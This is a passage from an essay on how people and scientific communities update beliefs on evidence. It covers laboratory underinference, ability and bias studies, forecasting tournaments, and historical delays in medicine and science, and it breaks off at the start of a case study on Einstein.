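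Unlike noise alone, this account can explain why both underinference and base-rate neglect occur. It also fits the 1975 study, in which training stopped people from underinferring on one type of problem but then made them overinfer on another. Its weakness is that outside the laboratory nobody knows exactly which problems a person has met, so researchers can easily assume whatever history fits the result.

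Resource-rational analysis starts instead from the cost of thinking. It asks which belief is best once the mental effort of being accurate counts against it. Glimcher (2022), in *Efficiently irrational*, argues that inconsistent choices reflect such a trade-off, because the brain uses more energy to represent values more precisely. In *Resource-rational account of sequential effects in human prediction*, the cost rises as beliefs become more certain, and the best belief is then

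posterior odds = (likelihood ratio × prior odds)^(1/(1 + λ))

where λ is the cost of certainty. If λ is 0, this is Bayes' rule. If λ is 1, the person takes the square root, so odds of 30 to 1 become about 5.5 to 1, or 85 percent.

In the terms of the previous section, this formula makes c, the weight on evidence, equal to d, the weight on the prior. Benjamin's averages do not fit this, since d was well above c whether people saw the evidence all at once or piece by piece. Assuming a different cost changes the prediction. In *Biases and Variability from Costly Bayesian Inference* (Prat-Carrabin, Meyniel and colleagues, 2021), a cost on precision makes estimated probabilities less extreme than the true ones, while a cost on unpredictability leads people to underestimate rare events. An explanation of this kind is hard to refute if researchers can choose the cost to fit the error, so they need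 to measure the cost of thinking separately.

### When it pays to discount evidence

Some underinference may not be an error. Suppose the 12 chips from the mostly red or mostly blue bag had been glued together in pairs of the same color, so that the second chip in each pair added no information. The eight red chips and four blue would then count as only four red and two blue, and the correct probability would fall from 97 to 84 percent. Someone who gave every chip half its apparent weight would be right. Scientists face a similar problem when many measurements come from one badly calibrated instrument.

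Strzalecki (2024), in *Variational Bayes and non-Bayesian Updating*, describes this kind of caution mathematically. Bayes' rule gives the belief that best balances closeness to the prior against fit with the data. A person who doubts their model of how the data arose can put less weight on the fit, which gives

posterior odds = prior odds × (likelihood ratio)^λ

Here λ stands for confidence in the model rather than the penalty for certainty. It is 1 with full confidence and lower with doubt. Statisticians have recommended such discounting to protect against a wrong model, although psychologists would record it as underinference.

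This defence only partly explains the laboratory data. To justify an answer of 70 percent in the 60-card problem, a person would need to believe there was about a 60 percent chance that the cards meant nothing. Doubt about the model also doesn't explain why people neglect base rates or overreact to weak evidence. Strzalecki shows that some combination of doubt and a preference for or against certainty can produce any pair of positive weights on the evidence and the prior, so a good fit to people's answers doesn't by itself show that they were being sensibly cautious.

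### More memory, more time, less noise

These accounts lead to different predictions about a more capable mind. If inference noise is the problem, a mind that computed more precisely would improve at once, and one with more time could repeat each calculation and average the results. Neither greater precision nor averaging would remove consistent biases.

If people consult too few possibilities, more time should help in the same way. For the draw of 12 chips, where the correct answer is 97 percent, two samples with the correction give an average answer of 73 percent, 20 give 93 percent, and 200 give 96 percent. A mind ten times as fast as a person could therefore remove most of this error.

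Learned shortcuts should improve with more capacity and wider experience, but could still fail on problems unlike any the mind has met, as new scientific questions often are. On the resource-rational account, if computation took less effort, greater accuracy would be worth pursuing, so beliefs should move closer to what Bayes' rule prescribes. How much closer depends on how quickly the effort falls and how hard the problems are.

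None of this would necessarily correct a wrong model. Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2015) make this point about addiction in *Optimal inference with suboptimal models*, arguing that poor choices can result from good inference based on mistaken prior beliefs. The students who thought that pharaohs typically ruled for 30 years would have made the same mistake with unlimited memory and perfect arithmetic. A list of real reigns would have helped them more. A more capable mind might be quicker to suspect its own assumptions and look for such a list, but experiments on noise and sampling can't show how much quicker.

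## Comparisons between people: does higher ability improve updating?

If a more capable mind would learn more from the same evidence, people who score higher on tests of ability should make smaller errors. On most tasks they do, though the differences are often modest, and a few well-known errors seem largely unrelated to ability.

### Bats, balls and urns

Many of these comparisons use the Cognitive Reflection Test, which the psychologist Shane Frederick introduced in 2005. It has three questions, each with a tempting wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost 110 cents together, the bat costs 100 cents more than the ball, and the test-taker has to find the price of the ball. Many people say 10 cents, but then the bat would cost 110 cents on its own. The right answer is 5 cents. Scores depend on both mathematical skill and the habit of checking one's first thought, so the test is only a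 rough substitute for an intelligence test.

Oechssler, Roider and Schmitz (2008), in *Cognitive Abilities and Behavioral Biases*, gave the test to 564 people, mostly German university students. They also gave them several classic problems, including Edwards's question about eight red and four blue draws, with urns of balls in place of bags of chips, and the question about Linda, the philosophy graduate.

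| | 0 or 1 correct on the test | 2 or 3 correct |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability for the mostly red urn (correct answer 97%) | 59% | 69% |
| Thought Linda more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller | 63% | 38% |
| Shift in an estimate caused by an arbitrary number | 7.8 points | 10.6 points |

The draws provide 4.9 bits of evidence. An answer of 59 percent reflects about half a bit of it, and an answer of 69 percent reflects 1.2 bits. If we treat each average as one person's answer, the high scorers used more than twice as much of the evidence as the low scorers, but still left three quarters of it unused.

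The last row concerns anchoring. The researchers asked half the participants whether more or less than 10 percent of people got all three test questions right, and asked the other half the same about 60 percent. Everyone then gave their own estimate, and those who had seen the higher number gave higher estimates. High scorers were at least as susceptible as low scorers, and the small difference between the groups could easily be chance.

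In the card experiment by Augenblick and colleagues, people overreacted to weak signals and underreacted to strong ones, but those who scored high on a three-question test made smaller errors of both kinds. On a scale where 1 is the correct weight, people who answered all three questions correctly gave weak signals 0.52 less weight than people who answered none correctly, and gave strong signals 0.15 more. That 0.15 is at least half of the average person's shortfall on strong signals.

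Participants also improved with practice. Over the experiment's 12 rounds, the weight on weak signals fell by 0.074 per round, or 0.81 in total, and the weight on strong signals rose by 0.008 per round, or 0.09 in total. A few minutes of practice went with a larger improvement on weak signals than the whole range of test scores did, but a smaller one on strong signals. The practice result is less secure because the researchers had planned the comparison of test scores in advance but not the comparison between rounds.

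Attention could explain part of the results of both studies. Someone who hurries through an online questionnaire will probably do badly on both the reflection test and the urn problems, whatever their ability.

### Finnish men and the price level

A better measure of ability comes from the Finnish army, which tests nearly every man in the country. According to a presentation by Weber, one of the economists who used the results, the men answer 120 questions at about age 19 and receive a score from 1 to 9, with about 4 percent getting the lowest score and 4 percent the highest. *IQ, Expectations, and Choice* (D'Acunto, Hoang and colleagues, 2019) matched these scores to a monthly survey from 2001 to 2015 that asked people to forecast inflation over the next 12 months.

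The lowest-scoring group missed by an average of 4.3 percentage points. The error fell steadily as scores rose, to about 2.6 points for men in the middle and 2.0 for the highest group. The pattern remained when the researchers compared men with similar education, income and jobs. In the version published in 2023, D'Acunto and colleagues report that high-IQ men's errors were half as large as other men's.

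Even so, the highest group predicted poorly. Inflation averaged 1.66 percent over the period, so a man who predicted zero every time would have done about as well.

These forecasts depend on what people know as well as on how they update. In a separate online survey of Americans, people with lower scores knew less about what inflation is, and tended to think of particular prices, such as petrol, when asked about it. But they also made larger errors when forecasting an abstract series of numbers that kept returning to its average, a task in which economic knowledge would not have helped.

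The researchers also followed individual Finns from one survey to the next. Men above the median in IQ revised their forecasts in the right direction but too far. Men below the median showed no clear pattern that fitted any standard theory of how people form expectations. Higher ability seems to have made updating more orderly, but the updates were still not accurate.

### Errors that clever people share

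Stanovich and West (2008), in *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability*, reported less encouraging results from seven studies, in which many biases had no correlation with cognitive ability. These biases included base-rate neglect, anchoring, the error about Linda, and myside bias, which is the tendency to judge evidence in favour of one's own opinions.

The result about Linda appears to contradict the German one, probably because of the design. Oechssler and colleagues showed both statements about Linda to every participant, so anyone who stopped to think could notice that the second was a special case of the first. Stanovich's group says in the British Psychological Society article *What intelligence tests miss* that base-rate neglect, anchoring and the Linda error are largely independent of intelligence when different people see different versions of a problem.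 A participant who reads only that 30 of 100 people are engineers has no second version to compare it with, and nothing draws attention to the number.

In a further experiment by Stanovich and West, higher ability did help. More able participants were, for instance, less prone to denominator neglect, the mistake of preferring 8 winning tickets in 100 to 1 in 10 because 8 is more than 1. *Investigating an alternate form of the cognitive reflection test* cites a 2011 study by Hoppe and Kusterer that linked reflection scores to both base-rate neglect and probability updating. Burgoyne and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*, note that scores on tests of rational thinking generally correlate with the ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

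These findings may mean that intelligence helps people correct an error once something has alerted them to it, but does less to help them notice it. That would matter for science, where nobody presents the two versions of a problem side by side. However, *Do Smart People Have Better Intuitions?* (2018) suggests that more intelligent people also have better first intuitions. When statistics conflicted with a stereotype, people with high cognitive capacity were better at following the statistics, even under a deadline. The probabilities seem to have come to mind quickly for them, with little need for deliberation.

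Most participants in Stanovich's research were also university students, who differ less in ability than the public does. A narrow range of ability makes any correlation look smaller, so finding no correlation among students is weaker evidence than it seems.

### Skin cream and gun control

A more worrying possibility is that ability makes some errors worse. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, asked 1,111 American adults to interpret an invented medical trial. Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, give the numbers:

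| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 |

The right answer is that people who used the cream were more likely to get worse than those who did not, since 75 percent of users got better, compared with 84 percent of non-users. The cream can seem to work because the largest number is in the top left of the table. Other participants saw the same numbers with the columns relabelled, or presented as data on how banning the carrying of concealed handguns affected crime in different cities.

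Across all versions, 59 percent of people gave the wrong answer. Numeracy, or skill with quantitative information, helped in the cream version, where three quarters of people in the top tenth for numeracy answered correctly. In the handgun ban version, only 57 percent of that group answered correctly, and whether numeracy helped depended on the person's politics. It helped liberals mainly when the table showed that the ban reduced crime, and conservatives mainly when the table showed the opposite.

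Kahan and colleagues estimated that highly numerate people were 45 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the right answer suited their politics than when it did not. Among less numerate people, the gap was 25 points. Their explanation, which they called motivated numeracy, was that people do the arithmetic only when they dislike the easy, wrong reading, and that numerate people are better at the arithmetic. The difference between the two gaps was 20 points, give or take 16, so the original data were compatible with a difference anywhere from 4 to 36 points.

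Later attempts to repeat the result have mostly failed. *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"* (2017), by Ballarini and Sloman, reported that politics affected people's answers but that numeracy did not increase the effect. A guest post on the Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* (2017) page, part of a site associated with Kahan's research, used their paper as an example of how replication can go wrong, because Ballarini and Sloman had been testing a way to reduce bias. Kahan and Peters argued that small samples of volunteers would not represent ordinary Americans well enough to show the effect.

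Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) designed a study to meet that objection, reported in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*. They recruited 2,355 people from a panel that represents the American population, which one of the original authors had agreed was suitable. They registered their plan in advance and covered five topics, including gun control.

People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the right answer suited their politics. But numeracy improved accuracy almost exactly as much when the right answer didn't suit their politics as when it did. On gun control, the pattern was the reverse of the 2017 result. Politics made a difference of 19 points among less numerate people and 2 points among more numerate people, although the gap between those two figures could be due to chance. Taxation was the only one of the five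 topics with a pattern similar to the 2017 result, and that could also be due to chance.

Stagnaro and colleagues also listed the earlier attempts, of which one, in Australia, had succeeded, six had failed, and three had given mixed results. *Motivated reasoning about climate change and the influence of Numeracy* is harder to classify. More numerate participants were better at telling apart the results of two invented studies, but the evidence on whether they were less biased towards their own side was inconclusive.

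Yu and Opfer's results were also mixed. Among 1,000 adults, they did not find motivated numeracy when they grouped people by political identity, but did when they grouped them by their existing beliefs about gun control. They registered their plan only after collecting and analysing data from 429 of the participants, which weakens the second finding. Showing the same numbers as shaded lines instead of a table had a much larger effect, with accuracy 75 percent higher regardless of people's politics.

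The claim that higher ability makes people more partisan when they read data now looks doubtful, at least for this task. The partisan bias itself looks real, and higher ability does not seem to remove it.

### Forecasting tournaments

Keeping up with evidence about the world can take months, far longer than the minutes a laboratory task lasts. From 2011 to 2015, an American intelligence research agency ran a tournament in which thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for world events, such as whether a country would leave the eurozone by a certain date. The psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. Forecasters could change their probabilities whenever they liked, and the organisers scored the forecasts by their squared errors.

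*The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers and colleagues, 2015) analysed more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 people over two years. The table shows how strongly several traits and conditions correlated with accuracy. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in accuracy that the trait or condition accounts for on its own.

| | Correlation with accuracy | Share of differences |
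|---|---|---|
| Frequency of updating | 0.49 | 24% |
| Working in a team | 0.30 | 9% |
| Abstract reasoning test | 0.23 | 5% |
| Training in probability | 0.17 | 3% |

The shares overlap, so they can't be added. The figure for reasoning is probably too low for the general population, because the volunteers were cleverer than average and so differed less from one another. If their spread in ability was 70 percent of the public's, for example, the correlation in the public would be about 0.32 and the share 10 percent, still well below the share for frequent updating.

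However, frequent updating may not itself make forecasts more accurate. People who often return to a question are more interested in it and read more about it. An old forecast also stayed in force until the forecaster changed it, so anyone who stopped paying attention became less accurate as new information came in.

Pavel Atanasov and colleagues (2020), in *Small Steps to Accuracy*, measured the size of forecasters' revisions as well as their number, over four years and nearly 500 questions. The most accurate forecasters made frequent, small changes, while less skilled ones tended to repeat their first answer or make rare, large changes. Frequent updaters scored higher on tests of knowledge and open-mindedness. Forecasters who made small changes scored higher on abstract reasoning, and their advantage came from their first forecasts, which were more accurate and so needed less correction.

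Most daily news about a distant event is weak evidence, and a habit of small revisions would protect against overreacting to it. But Bayes' rule requires a large revision when the evidence is strong.

The effects of training and teamwork are easier to interpret, because the organisers assigned volunteers to them at random. Welton Chang and colleagues (2016) report in *Developing Expert Political Judgment* that about an hour of training improved accuracy by 6 to 11 percent in each of the four years. Among other things, the training taught people to start with how often similar events had happened, which directly counters base-rate neglect. Teams let people share information and criticise each other's reasons.

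The organisers also put the top 2 percent of forecasters into elite teams, where they did even better. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner write that the ordinary volunteers scored higher on intelligence tests than about 70 percent of the public, and the elite forecasters scored higher than about 80 percent. The elite were much more accurate than the ordinary volunteers but only slightly more intelligent. Few of them were geniuses, and much of their advantage came from effort and method, which other people can learn.

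### From updating to discovery

None of these tasks requires anyone to think of a new theory. In *Invisible Geniuses* (2020), Ruchir Agarwal and Patrick Gaule studied something closer to that by tracing the later careers of people who competed as teenagers in the International Mathematical Olympiad between 1981 and 2000. Contestants try to solve six hard problems over two days, for a maximum of 42 points.

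Each additional point was associated with 2.6 percent more mathematics papers later in life and 4.5 percent more citations. Over ten points, this compounds to about 29 percent more papers and 55 percent more citations. Gold medallists were also about 50 times as likely as people with doctorates from the ten leading mathematics departments to win the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics.

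Agarwal and Gaule found no jump in later output among contestants who had only just scored enough for a medal. This suggests that the score reflects something about the person, and that the medal itself does not raise later output by creating opportunities. The score reflects years of practice and good coaching as well as natural ability.

Opportunity also mattered a great deal. Contestants from low-income countries went on to publish about a third fewer papers than contestants from rich countries with the same score, and received around half as many citations. By the figures above, the gap in papers is what we would expect from a score difference of roughly 16 points, which is a large part of the whole scale.

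Mathematicians also rarely have to wait for an experiment, so the same difference in talent might matter less in other fields.

### Beyond the human range

Better schooling could raise test scores and also improve updating, even if higher ability doesn't itself improve updating. D'Acunto and colleagues controlled for education, but the Finnish army tests men after they have spent most of their childhood in school, so their scores partly reflect their schooling. Nobody can randomly assign intelligence the way the tournament organisers randomly assigned training.

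Even the most and least able people in these studies have fairly similar minds. They have brains of about the same size and speed, and most grew up with access to much the same knowledge. Any conclusion about a far more capable mind therefore requires extending a trend well past the last observation, and the trends differ in shape.

In the Finnish data, the gain shrinks towards the top. The error fell by 1.7 points from the lowest group to the middle one, but by only 0.6 over the same number of steps from the middle to the highest. Each step is about 7.5 IQ points. The improvement must level off somewhere, because inflation depends partly on events that nobody can foresee. If the slower rate continued, forecasts would become perfect about 100 IQ points above the highest group, so the levelling off must start before that point, but the data can't show where.

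The Olympiad scores suggest the opposite. The contestants were already among the best young mathematicians in their countries, yet those who scored higher still produced more mathematics. If that pattern continued beyond the human range, a more capable mind could be a far better mathematician than any person while forecasting inflation only somewhat better than a good economist. Stronger and weaker AI models can also be compared, though their range of abilities may not match the human one.

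## Records of science: how long sufficient evidence went unused

Scientists record their results, criticise one another and repeat important experiments, so a field might use evidence well even if its members don't. Medicine offers the best chance to check this, because clinical trials of the same treatment report comparable numbers. Anyone can later combine those numbers year by year and compare the date when the combined evidence became convincing with the date when doctors acted on it.

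### Streptokinase

Most heart attacks happen because a clot blocks an artery that feeds the heart. Streptokinase dissolves clots, and between 1959 and 1988 researchers ran 33 trials of injecting it into a vein after a heart attack. Most of these trials were too small to show on their own whether the drug saved lives.

Lau, Antman and colleagues (1992) combined the results of trials of heart attack treatments in *Cumulative meta-analysis of therapeutic trials for myocardial infarction*. A meta-analysis pools several trials into one estimate, usually giving larger trials more weight. A cumulative meta-analysis repeats the calculation each time a new trial appears, so it shows what a well-informed reader could have known in any given year.

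By 1973, researchers had completed eight trials with 2,432 patients. In their combined results, the odds of dying with streptokinase were 0.74 times the odds without it (95 percent confidence interval 0.59 to 0.92), a statistically significant benefit. Another 25 trials, with 34,542 patients, later narrowed the interval but hardly changed the estimate. Two of them, GISSI in 1986 and ISIS-2 in 1988, enrolled more than four fifths of those later patients.

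The same researchers compared these dates with the advice experts gave in review articles and textbooks. Drummond Rennie and Iain Chalmers describe the results in the James Lind Library's *Systematic reviews of clinical trials* (2009). Fewer than half the experts recommended clot-dissolving drugs, even for particular kinds of patient, until 13 years after the trials could have shown that the drugs worked. The 1987 edition of the *Oxford Textbook of Medicine* still said that nobody had established a benefit.

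Part of this delay came before anyone published a pooled analysis of the trials, and part came after. For streptokinase, pooled analyses appeared in 1982, nine years into the 13-year delay. For antiplatelet drugs such as aspirin, experts recommended routine use ten years late, and the first meta-analysis was published four years into that delay. A better reasoner who had collected the trials could have saved those four years, but the answer was already in print for the other six.

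*Accumulating Research*, a survey of cumulative meta-analyses, lists many similar cases in which a review of earlier trials would have reduced the uncertainty about a treatment sooner. In some, researchers may have kept giving patients a placebo after existing trials could have shown that the treatment worked. But a collection of published examples can't show how common such delays are.

### Was the evidence sufficient in 1973?

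The 1973 result was weaker than it sounds. The estimate lies about 2.66 standard errors from no effect. If z is that distance, the evidence can favour a real effect over no effect by at most

largest likelihood ratio = e^(z²/2)

which here is about 34, or five bits. A doctor who had thought the drug as likely as not to work could then be up to 97 percent confident. One who thought that only one promising treatment in ten works could be at most 79 percent confident. Both figures assume that the trials were unbiased.

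Adding up the trials repeatedly also increases the chance of a false alarm. If researchers check a useless treatment after each of ten equal batches of patients, using the usual 5 percent threshold each time, it has about a 19 percent chance of looking effective at least once. Boesen and Gluud (2024), in *Intravenous streptokinase for myocardial infarction*, therefore required a more extreme result when fewer patients had taken part. By that standard, the evidence became conclusive only in 1985, at the end of a trial called ISAM, which would make most experts about a year late rather than the 13 years implied by Lau and colleagues' date.

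Boesen and Gluud also doubt that anyone should have pooled the early trials. Some compared streptokinase with a placebo, others with glucose, no treatment, or heparin, another drug that acts on clotting. Several of the largest had uncertain randomisation or let doctors know who was getting the drug. Their own date is uncertain too, because the number of patients they required ranged from about 5,500 to 32,700 depending on the assumptions.

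Strict Bayesians would not correct for repeated checks, because the likelihood ratio of a set of trials doesn't depend on how often someone adds them up. They would worry about the prior and about bias in the trials, and the history of magnesium shows why. *Misleading meta-analysis* (Egger and Davey Smith, 1995) describes seven small trials of magnesium after heart attacks. By 1990 their pooled result was significant at the 0.001 level, which the streptokinase trials had reached only in 1977, after 15 trials. In 1993 supporters urged doctors to adopt magnesium without further delay. Then ISIS-4, another very large trial, found no benefit.

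At that level of significance, the formula gives a likelihood ratio of up to about 220 in favour of magnesium. But the formula compares only a real effect with chance. It leaves out the possibility that researchers published the encouraging small trials and not the disappointing ones. A careful reasoner would have considered that possibility and wanted a large trial.

For streptokinase, though, some of the people running the large trials were already convinced that it worked. The ISIS-2 investigators wrote in 1985 that its benefit "cannot be accounted for by any plausible biases". They went ahead with a large trial because they thought the result needed confirming, at a time when many doctors distrusted meta-analysis. In the earlier trials, about 19 percent of patients in the comparison groups had died, so a drug that cut the risk by a fifth would save about four lives per hundred patients.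 If the investigators were right in 1985, many patients died avoidably while other people waited to be persuaded.

### Two literatures that did not meet

Evidence can also go unused because no one has read all of it. Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, found 25 articles reporting that fish oil changes the blood in certain ways, such as making it flow more easily. Another 34 articles suggested that similar changes might help people with Raynaud's syndrome, whose fingers turn white and numb in the cold because small blood vessels clamp shut. The two groups did not cite each other. In 1986 Swanson combined their findings and proposed in print that fish oil might help Raynaud's patients.

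Swanson (1989) reported in *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources of New Knowledge* that a trial had supported the idea. The full results appeared in *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989). Researchers gave 32 patients either fish oil or olive oil and cooled their hands. After six weeks, the typical patient on fish oil lasted 46.5 minutes before an attack, compared with 31.3 at the start. Among patients without an underlying disease, cooling no longer triggered an attack in five of the 11 on fish oil, compared with one of the nine on olive oil. Patients with an underlying disease did not benefit.

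This evidence is encouraging but weak. The researchers reported a p-value of 0.05 for the comparison of five patients with one, but an exact calculation shows that chance alone would produce a split at least this favourable to fish oil about 12 percent of the time.

Swanson's work is nevertheless a clear example of generating a hypothesis from existing records alone. A mind that had read every medical article could look for such links everywhere. It would find a great many, but we can't tell from one success what share of the others would hold up in a trial. This trial took 17 weeks, and greater intelligence would not have shortened the time the capsules needed to work.

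### How researchers respond to a replication

Historical cases rarely record what individual scientists believed. For *Psychologists Substantially (but Insufficiently) Update Their Beliefs After Replication Evidence*, McDiarmid (2021) recruited 1,096 psychologists and asked them directly. They read summaries of published findings and gave the probability that each effect was real and more than trivially small. A year or more later, they read the results of large replications run by many laboratories and answered again. McDiarmid calculated what each person's second answer would have been under Bayes' rule, given their first.

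| Average probability that the effect is real | Before | After | Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replication should have lowered confidence | 63% | 28% | 5% |
| Replication should have raised confidence | 68% | 80% | 97% |

If we treat each average as one person's belief, the psychologists lowered their belief by 2.1 bits when they should have lowered it by 5.0, and raised it by 0.9 bits when they should have raised it by 4.2. They therefore used between a fifth and a half of the evidence, about as much as the people in Benjamin's review of laboratory tasks. They still underinferred despite their professional training and a familiar subject.

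Self-interest doesn't seem to explain the delay. Psychologists with a personal stake in a finding gave it up about as readily as others did, and there was little sign that people became more critical of a replication's methods after seeing an unwelcome result. Those who had predicted their own reactions changed their beliefs more than they had expected to.

Some of the shortfall may be reasonable. The calculation assumes that the replication tested the same effect as the original, and a psychologist might suspect that a small difference in procedure mattered. But even participants who gave a replication the best possible ratings for quality and similarity ended at about 17 percent on average, when they should have been at 4. Participants also read short summaries and could probably guess the purpose of the study, which may have affected how much they changed their beliefs.

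Scientists can't respond to a failed replication until they hear about it. In 2021 the economists Marta Serra-Garcia and Uri Gneezy reported that after a finding failed to replicate, only 12 percent of later citations acknowledged the failure. *Beliefs and Social Networks* (Zollman 2025) describes a model that offers one possible explanation. A new claim can spread to anyone, but a correction interests only people who have already heard the claim, so fewer people can pass it on. Even if everyone in such a network were willing to update, many would still believe the error.

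### After an eminent scientist dies

The physicist Max Planck thought that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) tested a version of this claim in the life sciences. It compared the small fields of 452 eminent researchers who died while still active with similar fields whose leading figures were still alive.

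After a death, the star's former collaborators published 20.7 percent fewer papers in the field than expected. Scientists who had never worked with the star published 8.6 percent more. These newcomers came mostly from other fields and cited different earlier work, and the increase was concentrated in the papers that later proved most influential:

| Outsiders' papers, ranked by later citations | Change after the death |
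|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | −3% (could be chance) |
| 75th to 95th percentile | +13% |
| 95th to 99th percentile | +26% |
| Top 1 percent | +38% |

So some good work seems to have been delayed until the star died. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the prospect of challenging a leading figure itself deterred outsiders, although close collaborators in positions of influence could limit entry after the star's death. The stars had not generally kept outsiders away by controlling grants or journals.

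Azoulay and colleagues also note that earlier tests had found little support for the idea that established scientists are slower than novices to accept revolutionary theories. Their own results concern where researchers choose to work, and could arise without anyone misjudging the evidence. An outsider may see that a field needs a new approach and still decide that the argument is not worth making.

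### Why science demands so much evidence

In *Faster Than Science*, Yudkowsky draws a harsher conclusion, calling academic science "a highly inefficient processor of evidence". He argues that if prejudice or fashion shifts scientists three bits in the wrong direction, someone has to find three bits of real evidence just to bring them back to where they started. He adds that in some debates, the side with academic power keeps demanding more evidence for decades after the question should have been settled.

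Yudkowsky also thinks the rules of science build in delay on purpose. According to a summary of his 2008 essay *Science Doesn't Trust Your Rationality*, the rules require overwhelming experimental evidence because the profession doesn't rely on individuals to reason correctly. A scientist who reasons correctly can therefore know something before the profession accepts it, as Yudkowsky believes Einstein did with general relativity.

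These rules have a good defence, because a private chain of reasoning looks much the same from outside whether the reasoner is brilliant, mistaken or dishonest, whereas an experiment that strangers can repeat gives them a way to tell. Hanson pointed out that hindsight also favours confident theorists, because people forget the ones who were wrong. In 1993, the advocates of magnesium thought they had drawn the obvious conclusion from the data.

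However, careful inference can also expose harm that ordinary practice misses. The comparison of trials with expert advice found that one class of drugs for irregular heartbeats increased deaths. Doctors can ask for more evidence before adopting a treatment and still add up the evidence that already exists, and patients would have benefited from both.

The defence also concerns what a profession should accept, which can differ from what each member believes. A scientist can think a theory is 80 percent likely and spend years on it while agreeing that textbooks should wait. Science would lose much more if scientists also waited for the textbooks before thinking or acting, because nobody would propose the experiments needed to test new theories.

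### How stubborn people can help a group

Some philosophers go further and argue that a community can benefit from members who reason badly, because a field needs people working on different approaches. If 100 chemists all give one method a 60 percent chance of solving a problem and another a 20 percent chance, and each picks the one more likely to work, nobody will try the other.

In 1990 Philip Kitcher argued that ambition can lead scientists to divide their work between rival methods even when they agree completely about the evidence. If only the first chemist to succeed gets the credit, and 100 are using the favoured method, each has about a 0.6 percent chance of winning. A chemist who would have a 5 percent chance working alone on the other method therefore has a selfish reason to switch.

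Kevin Zollman's model relies on stubbornness or limited communication instead. Gabriel and O'Connor (2022), in *Can Confirmation Bias Improve Group Learning?*, use a version of it that works like this:

1. There are two methods, A and B. B succeeds slightly more often, but nobody knows that.
2. Each scientist begins with a random opinion of each method, equivalent to having seen a few successes and failures.
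3. In every round, each scientist uses the method that currently looks better to them. They then update by Bayes' rule on their own results and on those of the colleagues they are in contact with.
4. If early bad luck makes B look worse to everyone, they all switch to A. Nobody then produces new results about B, so the mistake can last forever.

A scientist's estimate of a method's success rate is

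successes / (successes + failures)

counting the imaginary ones they began with. Someone who starts with two of each estimates 50 percent, and three failures in a row reduce this to 2/7, or 29 percent. Someone who starts with 500 of each falls only to 49.9 percent and will probably keep testing the method. In a well-connected group of flexible people, one unlucky run can put everyone off B at once. Stubborn people, or people who hear from only a few colleagues, keep it alive long enough for its real success rate to show.

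Too much resistance to evidence is harmful. When Zollman combined very stubborn opinions with poor communication, some groups still disagreed after 10,000 rounds. Gabriel and O'Connor let simulated scientists ignore results that surprised them. A moderate tendency to do so often improved the group's accuracy, but a strong one split the group into permanent camps. *How should we promote transient diversity in science?* argues that whatever keeps a variety of approaches in use can also delay agreement on a good one. In his 2025 review, Zollman adds that variety matters only when the problem is hard, for example because the two methods are nearly equal.

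In the basic model, everyone updates perfectly on what they see, but the group fails because everyone chooses the experiment that currently looks best. It could avoid this without any stubbornness if a few members kept testing B while believing that A was probably better. This is hard to arrange among people because those few expect worse results from their own experiments, while everyone shares the benefit. The models therefore give a reason to tolerate some stubbornness in human communities, but they don't show that a more capable and better coordinated group would need it.

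### Delays that better thinking could have removed

Several kinds of delay combined in research on stomach ulcers. Two scientists proposed in 1875 that bacteria cause ulcers, and others soon saw bacteria in the stomachs of people and animals. But in 1954 a specialist named Palmer examined samples from more than 1,000 patients and found no bacteria. Most researchers dropped the idea and worked on stomach acid. In the 1980s Robin Warren and Barry Marshall argued that the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* was responsible, and in 2005 they shared a Nobel Prize for the discovery.

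Palmer had used a stain that hardly shows this bacterium, so the more than 1,000 samples all shared the same flaw and were weaker evidence than they appeared. Given the earlier sightings, a better reasoner might have noticed this and tried the silver stain that Warren later used, which already existed. Better inference and a simple test could have shortened this part of the delay by up to 25 years, though suspecting the stain would have taken some luck or insight.

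Institutions also contributed to the delay. A Greek doctor, John Lykoudis, began treating ulcer patients with antibiotics in 1958, apparently with great success. He could not get his results published, and the Greek authorities eventually fined him. More intelligence on his part would not have persuaded journals to publish him, although more careful readers might have taken him seriously or insisted on a controlled trial.

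Communication can fail even among ideal reasoners. Zollman gives the example of people who each draw three marbles from a bag and announce in turn whether they think it holds more red or more blue, without showing what they drew. Suppose the first three say "red" and the fourth draws two blue and one red. The first person must have drawn at least two reds, which cancels the fourth person's evidence, and the second announcement adds slightly more evidence for red. So the fourth says "red" too, and so does everyone after. The group can settle on the wrong colour even when its members' combined evidence is enough to find the right one. They would do better if they showed each other their marbles, roughly as a meta-analysis pools evidence from trials.

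Other delays last until new observations are made. ISIS-2 enrolled its 17,187 patients from 1985 to 1987. A perfect reasoner who distrusted the older streptokinase trials, for the reasons Boesen and Gluud give, would have had to wait for these patients to have heart attacks.

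## A case study: how Einstein reached general relativity

In most of the medical delays, doctors had evidence and did not use it. Albert Einstein is the standard example of the opposite, because he reached a correct theory with very little data. Yudkowsky treats him as a much weaker, human example of the ability he imagines in a machine that would think of general relativity after seeing three frames of a falling apple. Many of Einstein's notes and letters from those years survive, so historians can check how little data he used and how often he went wrong.

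### The argument from the armchair

In his 2008 essay *Einstein's Speed*, Yudkowsky argues that Einstein reached general relativity by looking for the simplest theory with the properties he thought a law of nature should have. Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity had already abolished absolute speed, so nobody in a closed room could tell how fast the room was moving. He then wanted to do the same for acceleration. All bodies fall at the same rate, which suggested that gravity was a kind of inertia.

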